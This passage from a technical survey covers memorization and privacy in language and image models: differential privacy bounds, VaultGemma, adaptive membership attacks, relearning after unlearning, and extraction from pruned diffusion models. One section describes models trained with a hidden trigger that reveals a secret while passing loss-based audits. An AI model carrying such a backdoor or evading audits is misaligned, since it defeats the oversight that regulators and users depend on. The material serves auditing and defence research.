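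They assume n independent records, each a list of d numbers, from a distribution with a positive, smooth density. Extreme values must be at least as rare as in a Gaussian distribution of some fixed width. The score must also vary gradually: between two points a short distance r apart, it may change by at most L × r^γ, where L is a constant and γ lies between 0 and 1. A higher γ means a smoother score. For the worst distribution that meets these conditions, the smallest average squared error any DP method can achieve is of the order

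max( n^(−2γ/(d+2γ+2)), (nε)^(−2γ/(d+γ+1)) )

up to constants and powers of log n. The first term is the best possible error without privacy. The second is the cost of privacy, and it matters only when it is the larger of the two, which happens when ε falls below about n^(−(γ+1)/(d+2γ+2)).

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the non-private term is 0.025 for d = 1, γ = 1 and 10,000 records. At ε = 1 the privacy term is only 0.002, so privacy does not affect the rate. At ε = 0.01 the privacy term is 0.046 and determines the error. The two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.025, a far stronger guarantee than developers of deep networks normally attempt.

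The algorithm that achieves this rate differs substantially from ordinary training. It sets records outside a large cube to zero and builds candidate scores from smooth bump functions on a grid. It then draws one candidate at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the loss rises, whereas a non-private method would pick the candidate with the lowest loss. Because the algorithm bounds how much one record can change the loss, it can set how quickly the probabilities fall to give the chosen ε. An exact draw would satisfy pure DP but is rarely feasible, so the algorithm approximates it with a random walk, and δ accounts for the approximation error.

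A diffusion model needs a score at every noise level, and estimating each one separately from the data would use more of the privacy budget each time. Gao and colleagues use half of ε for one score estimate and half for a noisy histogram, then combine the two into an estimate of the density. From this they can calculate the score at any noise level without using the data again. Because post-processing doesn't weaken differential privacy, a model with 1,000 denoising steps has the same guarantee as one with ten.

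They also prove that the finished model is close to optimal in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance is measured from the true source of the data, not from the training set. The empirical denoiser has the maximum distance, 1, because it always outputs a training point, while a smooth source would produce one of those exact points with probability zero. A model can therefore generalize better and leak less at the same time, at least when the source is smooth. Feldman's rare kinds are an exception because the other examples contain no information about their labels.

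The result is of little use for images in its present form. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and even with γ = 1, halving the non-private term would take 2^1538 times as many images. Real images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, but Gao and colleagues leave private methods that exploit this to future work.

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments in one or two dimensions. In one of them, a model learned the joint distribution of body mass index and waist size from a US health survey, and its error approached the non-private level as ε rose from 0.5 to 8. The random walk ran for 500,000 steps in these tests. The number of steps the theorem requires depends on unknown constants, so they do not formally certify that the runs met their stated ε.

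### Where privacy is lost during sampling

DP training limits what a model's weights reveal, but most users see only generated images. Cheng and colleagues studied how much those images reveal, treating the sampling procedure as the algorithm that must satisfy DP. Many diffusion samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, which can hide a training record if its influence on that step has a known limit.

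Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a trained network, so they used the empirical denoiser, which works directly from the private images. They made two changes to it. They clipped each image's contribution to a maximum length C, and they replaced the denominator in the weights, which depends on the data, with a fixed number. One record can then change the average over n images by at most 2C/n. With the denominator set to 1, as in the main experiments, a step of size Δs at noise level s has a privacy cost of

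μ = (2C/n) × √(2Δs/s³)

where a larger μ makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the data. The total cost of several steps is the square root of the sum of their squared costs.

On the usual schedule, μ grows roughly in proportion to 1/s, so the last steps account for most of the total. When every image contributes to every step, stopping at s = 5 gives a single output with ε ≈ 1, but the output looks like pure noise. Continuing to s = 0.1, where the picture is recognizable, raises ε to about 200.

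Cheng and colleagues therefore switch to a public model before the steps that would use a lot of the privacy budget. After the private steps, their sampler adds some noise back, and a network trained on other images finishes the picture. This network has no access to the private data, so its work is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

They also use only 25 randomly chosen private images for each output. The sampler uses the same 25 in every private step, because choosing new ones each time would keep pulling the output in different directions. Random selection therefore reduces the privacy loss once per output, not once per step. Over 50,000 outputs, each private image is used about 25 times on average.

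The guarantee covers all 50,000 released images together. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with δ = 10⁻⁵. A lower FID means the generated images more closely resemble real ones.

| Share of generation before the handoff | ε for 50,000 images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.30 | 45.7 |
| 62% | 1.69 | 29.7 |
| 65% | 6.29 | 25.0 |
| 67% | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| 70% | 108 | 16.4 |

Moving the handoff from 67% to 70% multiplies ε by four. These figures also look better than they would with a stricter δ, since 10⁻⁵ is only half of 1/n. Under a more conservative accounting method, ε for the 65% handoff rises from 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ to 12.9 at δ = 1/n².

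Much of the quality probably comes from the public network. With the handoff at 65%, using 200 private images per output instead of 25 raised ε from 6.3 to 49.6 and worsened FID from 25.0 to 35.1. Cheng and colleagues suggest that selecting fewer images weakens the erratic private steps and leaves more for the public network to correct.

The guarantee applies only to this sampler. If a company trains a network on private images in the ordinary way and uses it at every step, the sampling noise gives those images no proven protection. The close agreement between the two denoisers early in generation suggests where such a network might leak, but it does not bound the leakage.

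### What a claim of optimality would require

Cheng and colleagues' sampler also shows that a valid guarantee can be far from the best available. In their own comparison, DP-API, which relies on access to a public image model, reached an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.67. Both figures are much better than those of the 65% handoff.

A claim that the goldfish loss achieves an optimal trade-off between leakage and quality would need a measure of each, a stated set of data sources, and upper limits on leakage and quality loss that hold for all of those sources. The example of Mara's door code already rules out a strong limit on leakage for short secrets.

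The designers would also need to prove a lower bound, showing that every algorithm with the same leakage, including those not yet invented, loses at least about as much quality. Experiments cannot prove this, because a defence that outperforms every algorithm tested may still do worse than an untested one. Gao and colleagues could prove such a bound because DP imposes the same precise restriction on every algorithm that satisfies it. Requiring a low score on a particular extraction test is a much weaker restriction, and an algorithm could meet it while still leaking in ways the test does not detect.

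Leakage can also be measured in ways other than DP. For a publisher worried about copies of whole articles, the probability of reproducing any long passage might be a more suitable measure, and a heuristic could be close to optimal by that measure. Showing this would take a lower bound, and none of the defences in the previous section has one.

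## Experiments that attack the defences

Heuristic defences have no proof behind them, so the case for one depends on how hard someone has tried to break it. The designers usually run the first tests, often with attacks that other researchers built for undefended models. An adaptive evaluation is more demanding, because the evaluator uses knowledge of the defence to adjust the attack and concentrates on the records most likely to leak.

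### The most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues evaluated five defences for image classifiers in this way. They first measured how much exposure varies between records without a defence. They ran LiRA, the membership attack that compares models trained with and without a record, on 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training images on average, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Many of the most exposed images had wrong labels or unusual content, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

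An average can therefore hide a total loss of privacy for one record. The extreme case is Aerni and colleagues' absurd defence that exposes one person, which they call "name and shame". Over a dataset D, every membership attack on it satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

so an evaluator can make it look better just by adding records.

Because training thousands of models for every defence would take too much computing time, Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defence and planted 500 canaries, each in the training data of a random half of the models. On undefended models, images with random wrong labels were about as exposed as the most exposed real image. The 500 most exposed real images would have been a poor substitute for canaries, because the attack identified only 63% of them.

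Both the attack and the canaries had to suit the defence. HAMP replaces a model's confidence values with random ones, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Aerni and colleagues instead checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 slightly altered copies of an image, which nearly tripled the share of members they found. Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so mislabelled images made poor canaries. Images from a different dataset worked much better, together with an attack on the part of the network trained without labels.

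SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate, for each image, only the models that did not train on it. SELENA's designers proved that using only those models' answers leaks nothing about an image to someone who queries only that image. The proof does not cover what queries about other images reveal. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the data, models that trained on the mislabelled image help to label the near-duplicate and so pass the wrong label to the final model.

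The other two defences needed no special attack. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level, and data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Accuracy with canaries | Standard attack, ordinary images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
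| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

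The new figures for the heuristic defences are 7 to 56 times the old ones. Data-free distillation looks like the safest of the five under the standard test but is one of the two worst under the new one. Some researchers had argued that it protects privacy because its synthetic images do not look like the training images.

The DP-SGD models had almost no formal protection because Aerni and colleagues had tuned them for accuracy and treated DP-SGD as one more heuristic. Their ε was above 3,000 at medium accuracy and above 10⁸ at high accuracy. The high-accuracy version still leaked a third as much as HAMP, the best of the five other defences, and was three percentage points more accurate. Clipping presumably limits how much one unusual image can change the weights, even when the noise is too weak for a useful proof.

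This advantage disappeared near 92% accuracy, where DP-SGD leaked more than SELENA and was less accurate. Aerni and colleagues suspect that, without public data, no method can reach that accuracy and still protect the most exposed images. They cite Feldman's proof that accuracy on rare cases can require memorizing them.

#### Do canaries exaggerate the risk?

Designers of heuristic defences often reply that worst-case tests are too pessimistic. Aerni and colleagues partly agree. They tried to imitate the most exposed records in an ordinary dataset, rather than construct the kind of hostile dataset that auditors of DP software often use.

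The average, which was below 7% for all five defences, is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know how many of its customers an attacker could identify. It is a poor guide to the risk for a customer with an unusual record, and the canary figure is probably closer to that risk.

The canary figures are less reliable for defended models, because Aerni and colleagues checked only on undefended models that canaries match the most exposed real image. For SELENA, they searched CIFAR-10 and found a few real pairs of the dangerous kind, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". In a harsher test, every model's training data contained a copy of each mislabelled canary, and the attack found 99.7% of the canaries. They found no such pair of mislabelled near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and consider this test not entirely realistic. The 52.7% in the table is therefore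 better evidence about real data, though it may still be too high or too low for the most exposed real image.

#### From classifiers to language models

These experiments covered small image classifiers and a single dataset, and tested membership inference, not extraction. Applying the same method to language models requires suitable canaries. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) uses 10,000 random token strings as worst-case canaries and 10,000 ordinary conversations as average ones. It fine-tunes models including Pythia 1B and measures detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Its purpose is to compare attacks, not to rank defences.

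A fair test also needs members and non-members from the same source. Wang and colleagues found an easy way to get them from open models whose developers saved intermediate versions. Text used in training shortly before a version was saved comes from the same distribution as text used shortly afterwards, so the later text can serve as non-members for that version. They built a benchmark this way from Pythia and OLMo models with up to 7 billion weights. The benchmark removes the differences in content that had inflated earlier scores, but a test on randomly drawn passages still measures average exposure and could miss a few badly exposed records.

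### Near-copies that exact matching misses

An evaluator can also check directly whether a generative model still outputs protected text. Ippolito and colleagues warned that their own filter, which blocks exact runs of training text, gives a false sense of privacy because slightly altered copies can pass.

Cooper and colleagues measured how much copying tests for exact matches miss. Their search builds continuations one token at a time and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of all the continuations it found within five edits of the original. This works because memorized text is predictable. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87, so the search rarely needs to consider tokens the model ranks low. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 continuations, while a reliable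 estimate by sampling alone can take about 100,000.

Llama 1 13B reproduces the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* exactly 14% of the time, and with at most five edits at least 72% of the time. The search found that at least 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, while greedy decoding found 0.61% exactly and 1.62% with up to five edits. Rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages written after the model's training data ended, so lucky guesses alone do not explain the near-exact copies.

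Larger models produced many more near-copies. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies added 76 extractable passages for the model with 7 billion parameters and 1,606 for the one with 70 billion. Under the sampling rule they used, the larger model could not have produced exact copies of 1,289 of those 1,606 passages. The differences were often trivial. For example, one near-copy with an extra space after a dash came out 78% of the time.

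These models had no output filter, and one would have caught many of the copies. If a 50-token copy contains four edits or fewer, at least ten consecutive tokens of the original must survive, so a filter that blocks runs of ten would catch it, including when the only change is an extra space. A copy with five evenly spaced edits could pass. The measurements therefore weaken the case for tests that count only exact 50-token matches the most. They show that a filter for short runs can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

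### Text that returns after unlearning

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes material from a model. The attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service, but has neither the original model nor the full set of removed texts. The new training data must not contain the answer the attacker is trying to recover, since the model might otherwise learn it from that data.

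Hu and colleagues showed that brief fine-tuning on related text can restore information a model has unlearned. In one experiment, a model trained on facts about invented authors could name a book called *Le Petit Sultan*, but gave a made-up title after unlearning. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only another book by the same author, and it named *Le Petit Sultan* again. They recovered the name "Hermione Granger" similarly, using passages about other characters in the Harry Potter books. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further.

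A third experiment is the most directly relevant to copying. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize sentences from a Harry Potter novel, applied unlearning, and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model went back to completing the memorized sentences word for word. The descriptions contained no text from the novels, so the weights must still have held that wording.

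Whether an evaluator notices that unlearning has failed depends on the attack. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the accuracy of the model Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning and returned to 78.2% after fine-tuning. Storing the weights at lower precision recovered nothing, and neither did carefully designed prompts, so a tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that the method worked.

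Other methods fail against prompts alone. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven methods on 40 questions about invented authors. One of them, SimNPO, lost all its effect when the user brought back some of the removed knowledge in conversation. With the paper's own method, EASE, the answers still shared almost no four-word sequences with the originals.

Some recent methods also hold up better against fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which the best methods of the time lost more than 88% of their effect after the attacker trained on part of the removed material. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the attacker fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on two of five removed topics, and it then answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. An earlier method designed to resist relearning did much worse, scoring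 58% after fine-tuning on unrelated facts.

A model can resist an attack even if unlearning failed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were supposed to have unlearned hazardous knowledge. Some versions recovered little because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour, and others because it had barely changed them. The versions made with RMU and Adaptive-RMU, two methods that changed mainly the targeted knowledge, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Evaluators therefore have to check that a resistant model has forgotten something and still works.

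Most of these experiments test for facts rather than passages. A model can sometimes work out a fact from related knowledge, so a correct answer after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of hidden training text than a recovered sentence is. A publisher who wants a book removed would need tests that use the book's own wording, like the third experiment of Hu and colleagues.

### Images that survive pruning

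Some defences for image generators prune the model by switching off the few neurons or weights that seem responsible for copying. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) applied a pruning technique called Wanda to Stable Diffusion and reported that the pruned model resisted attempts to extract training images.

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested Wanda and a similar method, NeMo, with a stronger attack. They adjusted the numbers that encode the prompt, rather than its words, until the pruned model produced a known training image. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten outputs closely matched it.

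| Model | Original prompt | Adjusted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

Before pruning, the original prompts reproduced 98% of the images. If the adjusted numbers themselves contained the picture, the attack would work for any image. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the attack with images that the model had not memorized, and it reproduced at most 2% of them. Making the model generate an arbitrary image took more than 500 rounds of adjustment, ten times as many as the attack used.

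This attack requires the model's weights and a copy of the image, so an outsider cannot use it to discover unknown pictures. It does show that pruning left the images in the weights, which matters to a developer who has promised to delete a picture or who publishes a model that anyone can modify.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran an older attack, designed to revive broad concepts that a developer has removed from a model, and it failed against both pruning methods. If they had run only that attack, both methods would have looked safe. Their own defence repeatedly searches for inputs that reveal memorized images and retrains the whole model against them. It removes the images more reliably than pruning does, but the evidence comes only from the attacks they tried, so a different attack might still recover them.

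Their results also cast doubt on the idea behind pruning, that a memorized image is stored in a small set of weights. Different inputs that produced the same image activated different parts of the network, and NeMo and Wanda identified different sets of weights as storing it. Lian and colleagues' method, which edits a few attention heads, also depends on finding a small set of components, but this study did not test it.

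#### Partial copies

A model can also copy one object from a photograph and change everything around it. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with hand labels for 1,500 generated images. SSCD, a common similarity score for whole images, was 99.5% accurate at telling full copies from new images but, at the usual threshold, only 66% accurate at telling partial copies from new ones.

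Their own test separates each picture's foreground from its background and compares both with training images. They used it on NeMo, Wanda and a third method that retrains the model, with five images for each of 500 prompts. Most of the methods removed more than 90% of full copies and much of the background copying, but many copied foregrounds remained. The foreground is usually the part that matters to a copyright owner, since it may show a product or a character against a plain wall.

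Defences that deal with one prompt and one image at a time can also miss other training images that the same prompt leads to. When Di and colleagues generated 20 images per prompt, a single prompt could lead to as many as 17 different training images. They therefore extended NeMo to switch off neurons for whole groups of related prompts. On their scale, where turning a full copy into a new image earns 2 points, the average rose from 0.74 to 0.83, but the model still produced some full copies.

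Both studies relied mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because researchers have a large public list of prompts that make it copy training images. Di and colleagues tried the same prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and found little copying even without a defence. Cleaner training data may explain this, but the newer model may also have memorized images that other prompts would reveal.

### Models that pass an audit and still leak

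Auditors often judge memorization by a model's loss on a record, or by a related score. These scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns as it processes the record. Che and colleagues proved that these scores can mislead, because a model can memorize a record that nobody can extract and can also reveal a record that every loss-based score misses.

In an example of the first case, a document could end in a secret of four tokens. At each position, the model divides its probability equally between the true token and three decoys. The true token is far more probable than it would be without the document, so a loss-based audit reports memorization. But the model gives 4⁴ = 256 endings the same probability and nothing in it distinguishes the true one, so an attacker with one guess succeeds with probability 1/256.

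Che and colleagues trained Pythia 410M on data with this structure. A loss test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but 16 guesses recovered the secret in only 1 of 16 trials, about the rate expected by chance. The arrangement is fragile. If training made the true tokens slightly more probable than the decoys, greedy decoding would find the secret. Nobody knows whether ordinary training produces this arrangement.

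In the opposite case, which is more worrying for an auditor, the model behaves on the document exactly as if it had never been trained on it, but outputs the secret when prompted with an unrelated trigger phrase. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B to behave in roughly this way. The trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the opening of the document essentially never did.

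The leak was easier to detect when the secret was longer. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the common membership tests found 8% to 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%. For 16-token secrets, it found at least 94%, because the model had learned how the later tokens follow from the earlier ones. LiRA detected secrets of every length, though it needs extra models for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning thus weakened the signal but did not remove it as completely as the theorem allows.

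To completely remove the signal that LiRA detects, Che and colleagues left the model unchanged and put a lookup table in front of it that returned the secret whenever the trigger appeared. LiRA then did no better than guessing. This result provides little evidence about what neural networks memorize, since the secret was never in the weights, but a user of the finished service could not tell whether the secret came from the model or the table.

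They also tested whether unlearning would prevent the leak. Each model held one secret in plain text and another behind a trigger, and they applied two unlearning methods until both secrets appeared to be gone on a standard check. The extraction rate for the plain secret fell to between 2% and 12%. The trigger still produced the other secret every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The data that the methods were told to preserve included the trigger documents, so unlearning that worked as intended helped to preserve the leak.

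These results assume an adversary who controls the training run and wants the model to pass an audit, such as a dishonest developer or a compromised fine-tuning service. Someone who can only add documents to another company's training data cannot hide a secret this way if the original document containing it is also used for training. When Che and colleagues included that document, the loss-based scores exposed it at once. An honest developer can therefore learn more from a clean loss-based audit than a regulator can when the company has a reason to conceal copying.

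## Leakage measured in models trained with differential privacy

A DP guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage, but only experiments can show how far below that limit a trained model stays.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest openly released language model trained with DP from the start. The model has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 27B model. DP-SGD ran for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

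The noise at each step had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, which is the most one sequence could contribute. Much of the protection comes from random sampling. If the data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, each has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and an attacker does not know which steps used it.

The memorization test for VaultGemma used about a million training samples from across the data sources. Each model received 50 tokens from each sample, and its next 50 tokens counted as memorized if they matched the original exactly or differed by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some of its training data, but VaultGemma reproduced none.

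Finding no copies in a million random samples gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, though the sample may have missed the most exposed records. VaultGemma's lower quality may also partly explain the absence of copies, since weaker models tend to memorize less. The comparison did not include a non-private model of equal quality.

The table gives scores on three standard tests, in per cent.

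| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. DP may not account for the whole quality gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe.

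No larger language model pretrained with DP appears to have followed VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, mentions DP fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but the model it names as pretrained with DP is VaultGemma.

#### What seven copies do to the guarantee

Google drew documents from its sources at different rates and could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the group-privacy rule gives

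ε₇ = 7 × 2 = 14

δ₇ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e¹⁴ − 1)/(e² − 1) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

These two figures are calculated from the published parameters. Google does not report a guarantee for repeated documents, and a direct analysis of DP-SGD could give a tighter one.

The extraction bound limits an attacker's chance of recovering a random ten-digit number in one guess to about 1 in 1.2 billion if the number appears in one sequence, and about 1 in 7,000 if it appears in seven. For a four-digit PIN, the limit rises from 0.07% to almost 100%. A long document spans multiple sequences, so a name repeated throughout it can appear in many more than seven.

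The value of δ is less strict than it looks because, with 12.7 billion sequences, δ × n is about 1.4, when it should be far below 1. A smaller δ for the same model would require a larger ε.

### The same ε with different leakage

VaultGemma came from one training run with one set of hyperparameters. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu and colleagues trained many models with the same differential privacy guarantee and found that they leaked very different amounts.

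The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,000 Enron e-mails, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors. The secrets included phone numbers in the e-mails and each invented author's literary genre. For each ε between 1 and 16, the researchers varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, then set the noise to give that ε. They tried 60 combinations for each Llama 2 experiment. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement in predicting text, to exclude those that were private only because they had learned nothing.

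At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B named the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed very little about them. Repeating a run with the same settings changed the result much less than changing the settings did. The variation grew with ε, model size and the amount of training text. Settings that improved the model's predictions also tended to increase leakage, so a developer who tunes only for quality may choose a leakier model.

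This is consistent with the DP theorem, which sets only an upper limit on leakage. A model trained with a learning rate of zero satisfies every ε and leaks nothing. The privacy calculation uses the sampling probability, the noise and the number of steps, but not the learning rate, so two developers can report the same ε even if one of them moves the weights much further at every step.

The high leakage was also within the limit set by differential privacy. If an author were equally likely to write in any of ten genres, pure DP with ε = 8 would still allow an attacker to guess the genre correctly 99.97% of the time. The Llama 2 7B result came from a version of TOFU in which paraphrases had quadrupled the text, so several records could reveal the same author's genre. The guarantee for those records as a group was even weaker.

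The variation matters to a regulator setting a standard. When an agency publishes a count with random noise, adding more noise lowers both ε and the risk, so if the risk is acceptable at ε = 4, it is also acceptable at ε = 2. But with DP-SGD, a model at ε = 4 can leak more than a differently trained model at ε = 8. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that testing one model cannot certify its ε for other models. The regulator would have to test a wide range of settings or rely on a proven limit, and for some measures of memorization nobody has a useful one.

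### Audits that measure ε from below

An auditor can use the inequality for membership attacks in reverse. If an attack correctly flags a share TPR of the planted canaries and wrongly flags a share FPR of similar canaries left out of training, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

An attack that finds 10% of the canaries with a 1% false alarm rate shows that ε is at least 2.3, before the auditor allows for sampling error. If this lower bound exceeds the developer's claimed ε, the proof or the code must be wrong. If it is lower, the true ε could lie anywhere between the two.

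Early audits of language models found little leakage because their canaries were hard to detect. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed better ones, including pairs of rare tokens that never occur together in the training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, their canaries raised the true-positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. For a model with a theoretical ε of 4, they established a lower bound on ε of about 1. The auditor did not have to train comparison models or see the weights at every step.

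Audits of image classifiers find a similar gap. For models with a theoretical ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites lower bounds of about 1.3 when the auditor sees only the model's outputs and 2.2 when the auditor can inspect its internals. Its own method obtains a value between the two from a single training run, at least 1,000 fewer than the stronger audit needs.

Part of the gap comes from imperfect canaries. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model at a high sampling temperature to generate e-mails that contain improbable words but usually keep a normal structure. In some of their tests on models trained with DP, only these canaries showed a clear leak. They counted a leak as clear if an attack found 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members.

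The most unusual text is not always the best canary. When Mitchell and colleagues tested models trained without DP, random token strings were harder to detect than improbable e-mails unless the training data contained 30 copies of each. An auditor who used only random strings could miss a leak. They call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend using DP-SGD as well.

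### Fine-tuning on familiar data

Developers usually apply DP when fine-tuning a model that has already been pretrained on related text. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested whether leakage increases when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on text from its pretraining collections and on two datasets unlike them, chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles.

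The experiments compared four fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while last-layer tuning changes only the final layer. LoRA trains small matrices that adjust the existing weights, and prefix tuning trains extra vectors that the model processes along with the text. The attack used a comparison model fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the data.

The table gives the average AUC, the score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

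| Method | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Without DP, the averages were 0.98 for unfamiliar data and 1.00 for familiar data. Marek and colleagues conclude that leakage increases as the fine-tuning data become more similar to the pretraining data. They found that similar data leaked about as much whether or not they had been used in pretraining. At ε = 8, passages from one book collection scored 0.76 if they were in the pretraining data and 0.77 if they were not.

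The evidence for the general claim is modest. The average difference at ε = 8 is only 0.05, and most of it comes from prefix tuning. With last-layer tuning, the unfamiliar data leaked more.

The results at ε = 0.1 also raise a problem. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Exchanging the two changes two training records, so pure DP limits the expected AUC to

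e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε))

which is 0.55 at ε = 0.1. Even if the comparison model had trained on the non-members with the same guarantee, the limit would be about 0.60. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.75 on familiar data, and on three of the four collections its score was slightly higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8.

A correct guarantee does not permit that much leakage, so something else must have contributed. The members and non-members may have differed in content, choosing the best attack settings on the test data may have inflated the scores, or the DP training may have contained an error. Whatever the cause, it could also affect the scores at ε = 8, which weakens the case for the researchers' recommendation of an ε below 0.1.

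The attack did much worse when it used the original pretrained model for comparison, averaging 0.51 on unfamiliar data and 0.55 on familiar data at ε = 8. At ε = 0.1, attempts to extract canaries did about as well as random guessing.

After DP fine-tuning, models still reproduced most of the text they had memorized in pretraining. With most fine-tuning methods, they often reproduced more than 460 of the pretraining passages in the test. Prefix tuning lowered the number most, to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

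### Image generators

The amount an image generator leaks at a given ε can also depend on the kind of generator. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compared GANs with diffusion models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator trains on the private images, so training the generator is post-processing and the developer needs DP-SGD only for the discriminator. In a diffusion model, the network that produces the images trains on the private data directly.

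The GAN in the table adjusts how often its discriminator trains, except in the first row, where the GAN is the standard version and both models were trained without DP. A lower FID means more realistic images.

| ε | GAN: attack AUC | Diffusion: attack AUC | GAN: FID | Diffusion: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
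| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

At ε = 10, the attack was barely better than guessing on the GAN but still had some success on the diffusion model. At ε = 1, it had little success on either, but both models produced much worse images.

Sebag and colleagues attribute the difference to the diffusion model's training loss, which gives more weight to images with little noise. For images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is 5 at noise level 1 and 104 at noise level 0.1. A small change in the network can therefore cause a large change in the loss on a training image, which helps an attacker who measures that loss.

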